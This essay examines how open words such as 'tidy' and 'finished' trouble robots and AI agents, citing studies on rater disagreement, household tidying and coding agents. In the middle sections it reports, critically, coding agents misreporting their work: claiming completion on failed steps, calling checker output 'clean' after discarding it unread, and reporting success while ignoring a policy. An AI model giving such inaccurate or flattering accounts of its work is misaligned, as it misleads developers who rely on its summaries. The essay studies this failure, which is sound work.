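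A better test of whether a word is open is to see whether people apply it to the same cases. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask a varied group of raters whether a rule permits each of several cases, and score the disagreement about each case as:

d = 4x(1 − x)

Here x is the average verdict, from 0 if everyone says no to 1 if everyone says yes. If ten inspectors all call a drum empty, d is 0. If nine of them do, d is 0.36, and if they split evenly, d is 1. The score for the whole rule is the average of d over all the cases.

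Dong and colleagues also ran a cheaper version in which a language model stood in for the raters. This version distinguished rules written to sound clearer than they were from rules written to sound vaguer than they were, while simply asking a model to rate the ambiguity did not. That matters for an assistant that is supposed to notice when a word needs clarifying, because people may disagree about how to apply a rule that sounds decisive, such as "Keep the area completely clean." When the model was only told to answer as a certain kind of person, its answers covered a narrow range, so the researchers had it first write a paragraph about that person's values and concerns.

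### What counts as mess

A household robot told to clean a room has to decide which objects are out of place and where they belong. BEHAVIOR avoided this by specifying a formal goal for each activity. *Housekeep* (2022) instead defined a clean house using data on where people prefer to keep objects in tidy and untidy homes. A simulated robot then had to tidy a house it had not seen before, with no list of what to move. A system built on a language model and trained on some of the preferences did well with objects that had not appeared in its training.

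This makes the most common preference correct by definition. It is a sensible starting point, but a robot that follows it will put a guitar back on its stand every evening even if the owner likes it on the sofa. *TidyBot* (2023) makes the same criticism of systems that produce one general plan for everyone, and proposes that a robot infer separate sorting rules for each person.

*Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where a robot first needs to know more about the object. The robot has to tidy a desk with a carefully built Lego sports car on it. A person would see that tidying does not include taking the car apart and boxing the bricks. The robot needs more than the label "Lego", because the right action may differ for an advanced model and for something a toddler put together. Other objects may also partly hide the car.

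Their system combines a language model with a model that interprets images, and uses them to decide what the robot should look at more closely before it acts. They tested it on photographs of 70 real surfaces that needed cleaning. It did 12.9% better on average than systems that did not take a closer look. In trials with a physical robot, which used only two surfaces, it did 15% better.

By looking closely, the robot learns about the desk, but only indirectly about what the owner means by "tidy". A close-up can show that the car took hours to build, but not that its builder has lost interest and wants the bricks back. On the relevance theorists' account, the robot would use what it knows about model cars to narrow the meaning of "tidy" for the occasion. It would still have to guess whether this owner wants the car kept or taken apart.

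*CodeActionBench* (2026) also tests whether an agent controlling a robot can tell when it has succeeded. The agent writes code that makes the robot handle objects. It ends each attempt by declaring that it is done and stating whether it succeeded, based only on camera images, sensor readings and the results of its own actions. A separate program then checks the outcome. GPT-6 Astra correctly reported success in 54 of 55 successful attempts, and Claude Opus did so in 36 of 37 with one setup and 30 of 34 with another. The checking program sets the standard in these tasks, and the agents could usually recognise when they had met it. When an agent is told to tidy a desk, no such program exists, and it can check its work only by the owner's reaction.

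### When a program is finished

In the earlier example of the report, one sense of "finished" left open how much checking and correcting had to come first. The same ambiguity causes trouble in software, where *coding agents* (models that can edit files and run commands) now do hours of work and then write a short summary, which is often all that developers read.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to confirm item by item that a task was complete and that the feature worked. The agent replied that ten out of ten items were in place and that the whole chain was functional. When the developer then tried to add an extra IP address, they got an error because the database lacked the column for it. "Complete" can mean that every item on a list is done or that the feature works. The developer had asked about both,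 so the agent should have checked that the feature worked instead of stopping at the list.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares what agents wrote with the records of what they had done. Three of its cases depend on how broadly a word is interpreted.

| Words in the agent's report | What the agent had done | What the words would normally require |
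|---|---|---|
| "Done" | Merged the changes, passed 225 tests and pushed the result to a branch | The changes had reached the pull request that the user asked about |
| "All clean" | Run a code checker and kept only the line saying that it had checked 236 files | The checker had found no errors |
| "infinite scroll" | Built a list with a "Load more" button | More items appear as the user scrolls |

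"Infinite scroll" looks like ordinary broadening, from one kind of endless list to another. "Clean" and "done" are different. The agent called a result "clean" after filtering it out without reading it, which even a loose sense of the word doesn't cover, and a later check found a formatting error. "Done" was true of the merge, but the agent had pushed it to the wrong place, so the user still saw conflicts.

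Yang and colleagues also examined 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate collection of 339 such claims, which agents had admitted to after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

These sessions often leave the user's standard unstated, which makes it hard to say who misread whom. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, removed that doubt. They gave nine leading models 69 long projects, each with 5 to 15 steps, such as moving an interpreter from one version of a programming language to the next. Every step came with or referred to a specification, and a hidden set of tests decided whether the agent had met it. When an agent failed a step, its final report usually gave no warning:

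| Final report on a failed step | Share |
|---|---|
| The step is complete, with no gap mentioned | 52% |
| Names failing checks or missing features, but stops anyway | 26% |
| No final report | 19% |
| Gives the time limit as a reason for stopping | 3% |

A report of completion with no gap mentioned was therefore weak evidence, though its value depended on the model.

| Model | All steps that failed | Steps that failed after such a report |
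|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% |

Agents may use "complete" loosely, to mean good enough, or they may use it strictly and be mistaken. Some transcripts fit the first explanation. In one project, the agent's own checking tool flagged 11 problems, which the agent judged acceptable. But most of the evidence points to mistakes. Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. An agent's own tests are based on its reading of the specification, so they cannot expose a misreading. On a web-page layout task, one agent's program passed every public test but got the size of floating boxes wrong. Two of the public tests covered such boxes, compared with 22 of the hidden tests.

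Agents that passed the same steps had mostly compared their work with something independent, such as the original program or an official test suite. They had not necessarily worked longer, and only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. A stricter sense of "finished" would not have helped the layout agent, because it had no test that could have shown the boxes were wrong.

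*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes a similar case in business software. An agent had to schedule days off under a policy that required them to be consecutive, but it ignored the policy and reported success. One of the four typical failures the paper lists is mistaking success in the code for success in the task.

Agents' final reports are more reliable when they admit that the work is incomplete. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared final reports with the records from tasks in which agents build or improve other agents. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. A developer would therefore learn more by asking which checks the agent ran, and on which version, than by asking whether it has finished.

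### When models ask

An agent that cannot tell what a word requires could ask the user. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes earlier research on agents that had to fix software from incomplete descriptions of the problem. The agents fixed more problems when the user gave them extra information, but they had difficulty detecting that a description was incomplete, and an agent that doesn't notice a gap will not ask about it.

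Whether an agent stops for help also depends on its tools. In Chen, Zhao and colleagues' *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), agents had to repair software after the researchers added an obstacle that only outside help could remove. The agents usually found evidence of this within a few steps but rarely acted on it. They used up their whole budget in 34.0% of cases when they had no tool for handing the problem over, and in 6.7% when they had one. An obstacle such as a missing password differs from a word whose meaning is left open, but the result suggests that some agents guess partly because they have no easy way to stop.

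Developers have published general advice on this. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, calls for "interpreting instructions neither too literally nor too liberally". The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its guide to model behavior, told models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking a question. This is good advice, but an agent still needs to know how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do.

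### Three policies for an open word

Suppose an assistant receives the instruction "Send the report when it is finished." The manager may want a complete draft, with or without typing errors, or a version that someone has proofread. The assistant can follow one of three policies:

- **Take the commonest sense.** Assume that in 80% of such instructions, "finished" means a complete draft. The assistant always sends the draft and is wrong 20% of the time.
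- **Infer the sense from the purpose.** The assistant spends one minute finding out who will receive the report and why, and is then wrong 5% of the time.
- **Ask.** The question takes five minutes, including the interruption to the manager's work, and her answer settles the matter.

If a wrong choice costs C minutes, the expected costs are 0.2C, 1 + 0.05C and 5.

| Cost of a wrong choice | Commonest sense | Infer from the purpose | Ask | Best policy |
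|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes (a colleague ignores some typing errors) | 1 | 1.25 | 5 | Commonest sense |
| 40 minutes (a client wants a corrected copy) | 8 | 3 | 5 | Infer |
| 200 minutes (a printer has to redo the whole run) | 40 | 11 | 5 | Ask |

An assistant should use the most common sense of a word if a mistake would waste less than about seven minutes, and ask if it would waste more than 80. Between those limits, it should infer the intended sense. This range assumes that the assistant infers wrongly 5% of the time. If it is wrong 15% of the time, inferring is best only when a mistake would waste between 20 and about 27 minutes. Since models guess unstated requirements inconsistently, an employer should find out how often her assistant guesses right before relying on its guesses.

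So far the example has treated both mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that sending an unproofread report loses 200 minutes, while proofreading one unnecessarily loses ten. Always choosing the most frequent sense still loses 40 minutes on average. Always proofreading loses only eight, although it is the wrong reading four times out of five. Inferring the sense now loses 3.4 minutes and is better than asking, because most of the remaining mistakes are unnecessary proofreading. A robot should likewise leave the Lego car alone when in doubt, even if most Lego on most desks belongs in the box. This works because one of the two mistakes is easy to undo, but it doesn't help when neither sense is the safe one, as with the welder's argon.

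Measured figures for the effort of correcting a mistake are harder to find than assumed ones, but the software sessions allow a rough estimate. Yang and colleagues found that after a user challenged an unsupported claim, sorting out the problem took a median of three further user turns and a mean of 4.3. If a question takes one turn and prevents the problem, asking saves turns on average whenever the agent would otherwise go wrong more than about a quarter of the time.

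Often, though, asking a question would not have prevented the error. The agent that wrote "Done" could have asked the user what "done" meant, learnt that the pull request had to contain the changes, and still pushed them to the wrong place. Asking can settle what a word requires, but the agent still has to check that its work meets that requirement.

Asking takes less time per report if the assistant can reuse the answer. If the manager's answer covers the next ten reports, asking takes half a minute per report. Asking is then better than inferring the sense, however much time a mistake wastes, and better than choosing the most common sense if a mistake wastes more than two and a half minutes. But the saving depends on the later reports being similar in the ways that matter. If the manager was thinking of internal drafts when she said that typing errors could stay, and the tenth report goes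 to a regulator, the assistant has to recognise that her answer no longer applies.
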